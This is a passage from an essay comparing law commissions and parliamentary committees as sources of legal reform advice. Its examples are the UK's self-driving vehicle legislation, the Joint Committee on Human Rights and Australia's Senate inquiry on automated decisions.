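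That reply is sound but slightly too simple. Whoever designs a scheme chooses which options legislators see, and few MPs have time to examine a 300-page report closely. Even a recommendation on the burden of proof can involve a political choice. The commission reduces this danger when it sets out several options, as it did with leasehold prices, or when it leaves to ministers questions that are political and not merely controversial.

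The democratic argument for committees is also weaker than it appears. Half the members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights sit in the House of Lords, so voters did not elect them and cannot remove them. The other half are MPs for six of the 650 constituencies. Committees, like commissions, can only make recommendations, and Australia's government declined to adopt its Senate committee's main proposal. The democratic argument supports giving elected politicians the final choice, but not necessarily having them write the advice. It is most useful for deciding the order of work. Politicians can first debate publicly how much risk to accept, and a commission can then turn their answer into rules.

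### How committees use commission reports

British MPs and law commissioners have already divided the work in this way on self-driving vehicles. The House of Commons Transport Committee held an inquiry after the law commissions had published their scheme, and reported in September 2023. Its members used the commissions' work as evidence, so they did not need to work out who should answer for a crash. They supported new legislation and concentrated on matters such as how safe the vehicles should be. The government's aim was for the vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which the committee considered too weak and too vague. Parliament kept a similar standard in the 2024 Act, but elected members had by then challenged it in public.

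Committees also use commission reports when they examine bills. In the special House of Lords procedure for uncontroversial law reform bills, members can question the commissioners who wrote the proposals. Members can draw better questions and ready-made amendments from a report, but they still need enough votes to pass the amendments, as Ontario's commission found with Bill 194.

Australia's Senate committee also relied on other people's detailed work. For its recommendations on automated decisions, it adopted proposals from the Robodebt royal commission and a government review of privacy law. It had no report from the Australian Law Reform Commission, because no Attorney-General had referred the inquiry that the Commission had suggested.
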